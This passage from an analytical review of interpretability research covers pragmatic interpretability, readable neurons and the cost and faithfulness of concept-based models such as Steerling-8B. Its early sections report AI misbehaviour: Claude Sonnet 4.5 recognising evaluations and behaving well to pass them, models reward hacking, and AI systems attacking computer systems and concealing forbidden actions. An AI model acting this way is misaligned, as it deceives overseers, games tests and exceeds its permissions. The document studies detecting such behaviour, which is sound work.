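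Even someone who knew every part of a model might have to run the whole computation to predict what it would do. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, including the websites it visits and the replies it receives, so the easiest way to predict its behaviour may be to put it in those surroundings and watch. A coarse description, such as "this model exploits flaws in how people score its work", leaves out almost everything about the model but could still hold in situations that nobody has tried.

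### Judging explanations by the tasks they help with

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders did poorly in practical tasks. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a wider change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now works directly on problems that the safe development of artificial general intelligence depends on, choosing those that suit its skills and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), team leader Neel Nanda recommended proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a safety goal. One example would be finding an aim that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

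Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. By their account, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

Anthropic's researchers then used a steering vector, a direction in the hidden states associated with being tested. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

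v = average hidden state on texts about tests − average hidden state on other texts.

While the model runs, the software replaces each hidden state h with h − αv, where v is the direction for test awareness and α sets the strength of the change. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The researchers needed to know only which direction represented test awareness, not how the model recognised a test. Nanda noted that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

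The 8 per cent figure does not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the subtraction removed only part of the test awareness and pushing hidden states in any direction can disturb a model. The result is convincing only to the extent that vectors of the same size in unrelated directions don't have the same effect.

Monitoring may also need only a partial explanation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, built probes that detect this signal while the model is running. The probes don't show how the model planned to cheat, but a supervisor can use them to decide when to look more closely.

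In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda set a target for partial explanations. Detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses, 90 per cent of the time, should be enough to "muddle through" if other safety methods fill the gaps. On one reading of these figures, a tool can detect nine concepts in ten and notices each of those nine times in ten. If a dangerous concept appears at n separate moments, and the tool's lapses are independent, the chance of missing it every time is

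0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ.

The chance of missing a concept is 19 per cent if it appears once and about 10 per cent if it appears three times. Further appearances hardly help, because the tool always misses one concept in ten. Much therefore depends on whether those concepts are harmless.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. A team that accepts only projects with a clear use within ten years would have rejected their work.

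*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects on more practical grounds that interpretability work takes extra effort but, under the pragmatic approach, has to compete with methods that don't examine the model's internals. The projects that survive are those that do best on the chosen score, and they may not be the ones that taught anyone how the model works. The post recommends committing either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

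Some uses of interpretability are also hard to measure with a score. Amodei mentions decisions that the law requires people to explain, and scientific models that predict DNA and protein sequences without giving biologists any insight. He adds that opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued the ambitious programme for years and produced many of its best-known results, including attribution graphs. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it studies models' reasoning at several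 levels of abstraction, not only that of small components.

A complete account of how models work has proved difficult, and other work has become urgent. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. They may not be able to learn this from its output, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

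The team has made more progress with the approach of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who translate hidden states into text, but doesn't yet rely on the resulting monitors as its main safeguard. It now prioritises detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write out, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and studying how training generalises to new situations.

The decision shows where an experienced team expects quick results, not that a full account is impossible. Ten days earlier, Shone and Dunlap, two other researchers at Anthropic, had published some of the better evidence for the opposite view. They found that what a neuron adds to the hidden state keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact can be spread out and still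 be readable.

### The case that most neurons are readable

The most widely discussed challenge to the pessimists came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped develop methods at OpenAI for studying single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field gave up on neurons because it misread its early evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

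The most famous neuron that seemed to mix unrelated things, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that, on re-examination, the neuron turned out to respond to a V shape they share. The researcher, Cammarata, also returned to a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among dog neurons for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

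He then retrained the classifier with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have been full of odd mixtures instead.

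In language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that

- about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,
- about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and
- about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. In 2023, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in a project he had started at OpenAI.

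Better tools account for part of the difference. One neuron responds to the *Titanic*, but an automated tool also attributed several unrelated functions to it. In many of these cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only earlier words. Other neurons seem to mix concepts because they developed in small steps during training. One began by responding to the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

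Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it. The retrained image model is stronger evidence because the comparison changed only the architecture, but an image classifier has far less to store than a language model.

A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its strong activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second role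 for tornadoes.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- The model used it to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that any such replacement could restore.
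- The model used it to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong for 5 per cent of both active and inactive passages. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, there would be a 95 per cent chance of identifying the active one, but about 50 inactive ones would also be wrongly flagged. The simulation and writing tests are harder, since a vague description would rarely pass them.

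### From readable neurons to a readable model

Outside researchers disagreed about how much the essay had established. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' internal processes. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

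The number of neurons involved shows how large that gap may be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, the same limit that Tigges and colleagues used.

| Model family (dense) | Range of sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
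| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions behind a single token would take about 79 hours at one per second. A specific question, such as why the model wrote "have" instead of "has", may involve far fewer neurons.

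The post also suggests that neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers had not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

Readable neurons don't guarantee readable hidden states either. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress many features into the hidden states that pass between layers, where space is limited, but not into the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the features in the hidden states remain hard to separate.

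testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. Neuron descriptions come from text that researchers already have. A description that fits ordinary text very well may fail in the unusual situation where a model does something new.

### What automated research might change

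Gemma 3's largest version has about 1.3 million neurons. At ten minutes each, describing them all would take one person more than 100 working years. Ten thousand AI agents working at the same speed would need less than a day. Automation therefore weakens the objection that a full account would take too long, and Cammarata's programme relies on automation. Automation works well for single neurons because software can check a description against the neuron's activations.

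Using agents to investigate models does less to answer the argument from complexity. Agents could consult a million descriptions, but they would still have to give people a short answer, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out. For a question such as whether a model has a hidden aim, there is also no known correct answer to check against. People would have to trust the agents' selection or test it separately, and the agents may share the faults of the models they investigate.

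### What each side would have to show

Supporters of partial explanations need practical tasks on which looking inside a model works better than behavioural testing, which involves trying many inputs and examining what the model writes. The Sonnet 4.5 case comes close, since the usual tests found nothing and a change to the hidden states exposed a problem. A fair comparison would give both sides the same time and computing power, and let the behavioural testers use theirs to make the tests more realistic. It should also include faults that nobody had named in advance, because a probe can detect only what its designers thought to look for.

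Those who hope for a full account need to turn descriptions of neurons into predictions about whole models. Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test, concerns only individual neurons, even if it holds up. Leo Gao and colleagues went further on a small scale, using a circuit for closing brackets to predict which lists a sparse model would get wrong. For a large model, researchers could use the neuron descriptions alone to list the conditions under which they expect it to break a rule, then run it under those conditions and count how often it does.

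## Does interpretability cost performance, and does the cost grow with scale?

After-the-fact explanations don't affect a model's performance, so the question of cost concerns models with built-in interpretability. Such a model can be more expensive than an ordinary one in four ways:

- Loss: it predicts held-out data less well than an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation.
- Benchmarks: it solves fewer problems.
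- Computation: it takes more arithmetic to train or to run.
- Labelling: someone has to produce the concept labels.

A design that saves one resource can require more of another. Weight-sparse models, for example, need no labels but far more computation than ordinary models.

### Why results from tables of data don't settle the matter

Rudin's argument that readable models need not be less accurate relied mainly on tabular data. In their survey, Yutong Gao and colleagues cite Rudin's paper as evidence that large language models can also combine readable structure with competitive performance. But language modeling is a very different task, because the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary for every token, while a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend gives a single yes-or-no answer.

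Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, express the difficulty in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Suppose a model computes concepts C from a representation Z, and its prediction Ŷ from those concepts alone. If Y is the correct output, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z).

The concepts can't contain more information about the output than the representation they came from, and the prediction can't contain more than the concepts. With tabular data, the columns may already be the concepts, in which case the model loses no information at that step. With text, it can lose a lot. Suppose the full hidden state narrows the next word down to five equally likely options, while topic and tone alone leave 50. The cross-entropy loss is then about 1.6 nats (ln 5) with the full hidden state and 3.9 nats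 (ln 50) with only the concepts.

This limit applies only to models that pass all their information through named concepts. Designers can avoid it by adding unlabelled concepts or a residual component, but any good performance may then come mostly from these unnamed parts.

### A scaling study with and without concepts

Madsen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the performance loss from interpretability grows with scale. They compared autoregressive language models and block-by-block diffusion models, each with and without Steerling's concept layer. The architecture, training text and optimiser were otherwise the same within each pair. The models had about 10 million to 5 billion weights, excluding the concept layer.

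A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best balance, the researchers trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, fitted a curve to the losses and took its lowest point. They did this at four budgets per family and fitted a power law to the results:

L*(C) = a · Cˢ,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and L* is the lowest loss achievable with them. If s is −0.060, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.060), or 0.87. They also fitted a second formula to all the models in a family:

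L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The ranges in the table are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Family | Exponent s | Change in loss with ten times the computation | L∞, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | −13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
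| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | −15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | −11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | −15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that building in interpretability causes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty".

### Is the offset really fixed?

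The reported offset is a difference between exponents, not a constant gap in loss. With every tenfold increase in computation, the ratio between the two losses changes by about 2 per cent for the autoregressive pair (exponents of −0.060 and −0.070) and by about 4 per cent for the diffusion pair. Both changes favour the models with concepts. Taken literally, the fits imply that these models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Nothing in the design explains why they should, since the concept layer only rewrites the final hidden state as a sum.

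A more likely explanation, from Madsen and colleagues, is that every model used Steerling-8B's full library of concepts, which takes up a larger share of the computation in a small model than in a large one. Their formulas for operations per token can be used to calculate that share at each model size.

| Weights outside the concept layer | Concept layer's share of all weights | Extra computation per token |
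|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 200 million | 38% | 31% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

At the smallest size, the concept layer almost triples the computation per token, so the model can train on only about a third as much text with the same compute budget. This raises the small models' losses and makes the curve look steeper than it otherwise would.

The gap between paired models combines the overhead of the library, which has to shrink as models grow, with any harm from making predictions through concepts. That harm could grow with scale and go unnoticed because the overhead is shrinking. The fits can't separate the two effects, but researchers could do so by giving the ordinary models the same number of extra weights, or by enlarging the library along with the model.

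The budgets also differed between the two kinds of model. The ordinary models used 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. The models with concepts used 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 1.1 × 10²⁰ and 3.09 × 10²⁰, because the library distorted the results at the lowest budget. The two can therefore be compared directly only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, a tenfold range. Across both kinds, the highest budget is about 50 times the lowest, which is less than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no ordinary counterpart trained on the same text.

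The most useful number would be the gap in nats between paired models at each budget. The paper plots the losses but doesn't report the gaps, and L∞ is a poor substitute because its intervals are wide. For the diffusion models with concepts, the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47 nats.

The concept layer also changed how the best model size grows with the amount of computation, C. The best number of weights grew in proportion to C^0.528 in ordinary autoregressive models and C^0.621 in those with concepts, and the confidence intervals for the exponents don't overlap. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore 3.4 times as large without concepts and 4.2 times as large with them. Madsen and colleagues call the 0.093 shift in the exponent small, although elsewhere in the paper they describe a shift of 0.11 in the same exponent as substantial.

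Their best evidence about larger scales is a prediction of Steerling-8B's loss. The second formula, fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicted 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good result, since Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in the fit. It suggests that nothing goes badly wrong with the design between those scales.

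However, this test compares Steerling-8B with smaller versions of itself, not with an ordinary model. An error of 0.11 nats also matters, because lowering the loss from 2.72 to 2.61 takes about 2.2 times as much computation under the scaling exponent for ordinary diffusion models, and more if the curve flattens. The test could therefore miss a drop in performance from interpretability that would take twice the computation to make up.

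Madsen and colleagues found that larger models relied more on their concepts and less on the remainder. This matters because a model could also keep its performance by relying more on the remainder. They measured the concepts' share of each logit by adding up the absolute sizes of the contributions from the known concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the remainder. The concepts' share rose with computation and reached 87.6 per cent in Steerling-8B, compared with 91.5 per cent predicted from the small models. But this measure counts known and unlabelled concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the performance depends on named concepts.

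The study's results suggest that this design's performance loss probably doesn't grow steeply with scale, at least up to 8 billion weights. They don't establish how large the loss is or whether it is constant.

### What happens without a remainder

The loss in performance is easier to see when designers remove the parts of a model that nobody can interpret. Madsen and colleagues trained two versions of a model with about 1.5 billion weights, one with an uninterpretable remainder and one without.

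The version without a remainder had a higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, it levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the version with a remainder. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing the remainder nearly halved the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers didn't know how this gap would grow in larger models.

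Some interpretability features had little effect on performance. Training a model to respond to steering lowered its average score on five benchmarks from 52.0 to 51.9 per cent. Storing the unlabelled concepts in compressed form made that part of the model about 15 times smaller at Steerling's scale and had no visible effect on performance, but it made the explanations less complete because the concepts' share of the logits fell from about 90 to 80 per cent.

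Barbiero and colleagues compared several designs on equal terms in June 2026. They trained five small language models on short children's stories, with the same text, the same basic network and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. One was an ordinary model, and the other four used 623 concepts:

- a strict bottleneck, which predicts from named concepts alone,
- a bottleneck with an unrestricted remainder,
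- a small imitation of Steerling, and
- the researchers' own design, ICRM.

ICRM adds a correction r to a prediction F that uses only the concepts:

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z).

F learns to predict the next token as well as it can without the correction. The correction learns to supply what F misses, but the training software prevents it from influencing what F learns. Otherwise, the correction might do work that the concepts could have done.

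The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The strict bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model, a difference in loss of at least 2.3 nats. Adding a remainder closed most of the gap, and ICRM did best of the four readable designs, but with its correction switched off it performed about as badly as the strict bottleneck.

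Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", and claim in their abstract that their models match ordinary ones. Their detailed results support the weaker claim that a remainder closes most of the gap. The comparison also slightly favoured the readable designs, which had between 4.9 and 9.8 million weights (ICRM had 6 million), while the ordinary model had 4.2 million.

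Nearly all of ICRM's advantage over the strict bottleneck came from the part that its concepts don't explain. The concept-based image generators also produced much worse pictures without the unlabelled channel. These designs lose little performance because they don't require the whole computation to be interpretable. Models lose more performance the closer they come to predicting from named concepts alone.

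### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six ordinary open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025. They report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the six models' average score, although each of them used 2 to 16 times as much computation as it did.

The table estimates training computation for all seven models with a standard formula, 6 × weights × tokens, using the sizes in the models' names and the token counts their developers published. Base scores are averages over seven benchmarks. Scores for the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow users' requests, are averages over six.

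| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations | Relative to Steerling-8B | Base score | Instruction-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1.35 | 6.5 × 10²² | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.3 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.3 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2.3 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.6 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
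| Gemma 1 7B | 6 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 3.9 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 11.1 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The estimate for Steerling-8B is lower than the official 7.6 × 10²² because the simple formula leaves out attention and most of the concept layer's extra computation. By either figure, LLaMA2, DeepSeek and LLaDA used less than twice as much computation as Steerling-8B, so the claim about every peer is wrong. The paper also says Steerling-8B outperforms models trained on comparable budgets, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

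The six base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points behind, or about 11 per cent. The gap is larger after instruction tuning, when the five ordinary models average 45.4 and Steerling-8B is 11.8 points behind, or 26 per cent.

Steerling-8B's lead over the base versions of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from one benchmark, GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths problems. Steerling-8B solved 44.4 per cent of them, LLaMA2 13.1 per cent and DeepSeek 17.4 per cent. Without GSM8K, the average scores would be 52.9 for Steerling-8B, 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Steerling-8B had solved 14 per cent of the GSM8K problems before a later stage of training that included extra maths.

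LLaDA may be the most informative comparison because, like Steerling-8B, it is a masked diffusion model. With about 1.7 times the computation, LLaDA's base version scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B, and its instruction-tuned version scored 21 points higher.

These gaps don't show how much interpretability lowers performance, though, because the models differ in many other ways. Maths and code made up only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in Steerling-8B's main training run. The researchers also masked too many tokens late in that run, which caused the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, to fall by about a quarter from its peak. Further training with less masking raised the score to 46.4 per cent, but LLaDA scored 65.9 per cent. Some of the shortfall is therefore due to training choices unrelated to concepts.

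Isolating the effect of the concepts would require training an ordinary diffusion model of the same size on the same text. Steerling-8B's main run took about 161,000 A100 GPU-hours, so this control would be expensive for a small company, but a leading laboratory could easily afford it.

### Results on narrower tasks

Sun and colleagues report almost no loss of performance for CB-LLM, their method of adding named concepts to an existing language model. One version classifies texts through several hundred concepts, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. The table compares its accuracy with that of RoBERTa, an ordinary model trained for the same tasks.

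| Dataset | Concepts, uncorrected labels | Concepts, corrected labels | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With corrected concept labels, the readable model does slightly better than the ordinary one on two datasets and slightly worse on two. But the correction uses each training text's true category. Software scores how well each concept fits the text, and the correction then sets the score to zero if the concept belongs to a different category. For example, if a positive restaurant review complains about high prices, its score for "overpriced" becomes zero. The concept neurons therefore learn partly to detect the category, and some of the accuracy comes from making them less faithful to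 their concepts.

Sun and colleagues used Llama 3 to calculate the perplexity of text from the version that generates text, where lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing. On business reviews, the concept model's perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The concept model also had higher perplexity on news (18.3 against 12.5) and film reviews (116 against 85), but lower perplexity on encyclopedia entries (37.6 against 41.5).

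Sun and colleagues consider these differences unimportant because the perplexity of badly written text can rise to about 500. That argument is reasonable for fluency, but the test doesn't show whether the model kept its knowledge or reasoning ability. The adversarial training that made steering effective also raised perplexity on all four datasets, including from 59 to 116 on film reviews.

### The cost of removing connections

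Weight-sparse models show the clearest trade-off between interpretability and performance. When Leo Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the loss rose. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. A wider model has more places to put each connection, so the pattern of connections can store more information. Recording the position of one nonzero weight takes about 20 bits if there are a million possible places and 30 bits if there are a billion.

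Size therefore helps, but Leo Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. The chips used for neural networks work best on full tables of numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the software processes the zeros as well, it performs about 1,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result. Software that skips the zeros could reduce this waste, but skipping them is difficult during training because the method calculates an update for every weight, including those currently at zero. The method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

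Better software may narrow the gap, but Leo Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones, or to reach the level of the best models. They hope instead to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a sparse equivalent would need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations at current efficiency. That is about 400 to 4,000 times as many as Steerling-8B used.

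The team had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so interpretability seems to become harder to preserve as these models grow, even for a developer who has enough computing power.

### Labelling and running costs

Software now does most of the labelling for concept-based models. Sun and colleagues labelled 560,000 texts in about 1.6 hours using a small model that compares the meaning of a text with the name of each concept. A large language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000.

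Madsen and colleagues labelled the main training text for Steerling-8B with a model of about 0.6 billion weights. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so labelling 1.24 trillion tokens took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. That is 2 per cent of the computation for training Steerling-8B, and it would be about 0.2 per cent for a model with 100 billion weights trained on the same text. The estimate leaves out the work of creating and checking the library, and it doesn't account for labels that are wrong.

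The computation added by the concept layer also depends on the size of the concept library. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. By their formula, one million known concepts would add about 90 per cent to the computation of a model the size of Steerling-8B, unless the software stopped scoring every concept for every token. The low overhead at 8 billion weights is therefore partly due to the small library.

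Generating text by diffusion can also require more computation. When Steerling-8B fills in a block one token at a time, it processes all 64 positions 64 times, or 4,096 positions. An autoregressive model that reuses its stored results processes only 64 for the same number of tokens. Filling in several tokens at once would reduce the difference. The concept layer doesn't require diffusion, since the scaling study included autoregressive models with concepts.

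### Use by leading developers

Barbiero and colleagues described Steerling-8B as the largest concept-based model available in mid-2026. If so, no leading developer had released a larger model that predicts through named concepts by then. OpenAI has published the weights of its sparse models, but these are small research models. Leading developers use mixture-of-experts designs, but not to make the models readable.

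This lack of adoption is only weak evidence that interpretability reduces performance. Developers may also be reluctant to change training methods that already work, or may see little commercial demand for readable models. It also means that nobody outside these companies can compare a readable model with an ordinary one at the scale of today's best systems.

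## Do built-in explanations reflect how the model computes its output?

Readable designs often keep their performance by leaving part of the computation unlabelled, so good benchmark scores don't show that their explanations are faithful. Steerling-8B is useful to examine because Madsen and colleagues set out five exact conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect, while interpretation and coverage concern what the variables mean and how much of the output they account for. An explanation can be right about cause and effect and still mislead people if a variable has the wrong name.

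### Why the parts always add up

Steerling's remainder r is whatever is left of the final hidden state h after the software subtracts the named part k and the unlabelled part u. The sum of the parts is therefore

k + u + r = k + u + (h − k − u) = h.

Both k and u cancel out, so the sum equals h whatever they contain. In the earlier example, the logit for "goal" was 4.0. The table compares that example's split of the logit with one that uses arbitrary numbers for the concepts.

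| Part | Original example | Arbitrary concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 2.0 | −7.0 |
| Informal tone | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| All unlabelled concepts | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| Remainder | 0.6 | −4.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The arbitrary version also passes the simplest intervention test. Setting "sports" to zero while holding everything else fixed raises the logit from 4.0 to 11.0, exactly as expected from the table. Anyone could attach a layer of random concepts to an ordinary language model and get equally precise explanations. The match is exact because the last step simply adds the concepts' contributions, so it is no evidence that the model has learned to use the concepts.

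The result also depends on holding the remainder fixed. If the software recalculated it after the change, the remainder would become −11.5 and the logit would return to 4.0.

Removing the remainder is a better test. In the original example, the logit falls slightly, to 3.4, but with arbitrary concepts it rises to 8.5. Errors as large as the second in every other logit would ruin the model's predictions. If a model still works without its remainder, the concepts must contain most of the information it needs.

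### What training adds

Training gives the split its content, through the concept and reconstruction losses and through dropout, the random removal of the remainder.

In its February release announcement, Guide Labs reported that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is evidence that the model's output depends mostly on the concepts, and dropout had prepared the model for the change. The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a smaller model trained without a remainder performed much worse. One possible explanation is that the remainder helps a model learn but matters less after training. Another is that benchmark scores miss errors that would show up in the loss.

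However, the test leaves all the unlabelled concepts in place. These learn to supply whatever the named concepts miss, so a model could pass even if its named concepts contributed almost nothing. Removing the unlabelled concepts as well would show how much the model can do with the named ones alone.

### How much of the output the concepts account for

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage with a score they call concept contribution:

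(|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |r · W_y|).

Here W_y is again the token's list of weights. In the original example, the score is 3.4/4.0, or 0.85.

Steerling's score, averaged over predictions on held-out text, was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after the later stage with extra maths and code, and 0.893 after instruction tuning. The remainder's share therefore fell from about 15 to 11 per cent.

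The score would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unlabelled ones 3.3. It can also be high when large contributions cancel. If the named concepts contributed +50, the unlabelled ones −46.6 and the remainder +0.6, the logit would still be 4.0 but the score would be 0.994. A high score means only that the remainder is small relative to the other contributions, which people may still be unable to understand.

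Madsen and colleagues don't report the named concepts' share separately. The unlabelled share is probably substantial, since compressing only the unlabelled concepts lowered a smaller model's combined score by about 0.10. Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the code released with the model, includes a notebook that splits each logit into its named, unlabelled and remainder parts, so outside researchers could measure the named share.

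The share matters because the unlabelled concepts are harder to interpret. Guide Labs names an unlabelled concept by looking at the tokens whose logits it raises most. These concepts mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's own numbers, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones. A language model rated both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness, so such ratings may not detect the difference.

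### Overlap between named and unlabelled concepts

Even an exact share would be hard to interpret if the named and unlabelled concepts encoded the same information. Suppose the topic of sport adds 2.0 to a logit. All of it could come from the named sports concept, or 0.5 could come from that concept and 1.5 from the unlabelled ones. The output would be the same, but in the second case the explanation would attribute only 0.5 to sport, and switching off the named concept would leave most of the effect in place.

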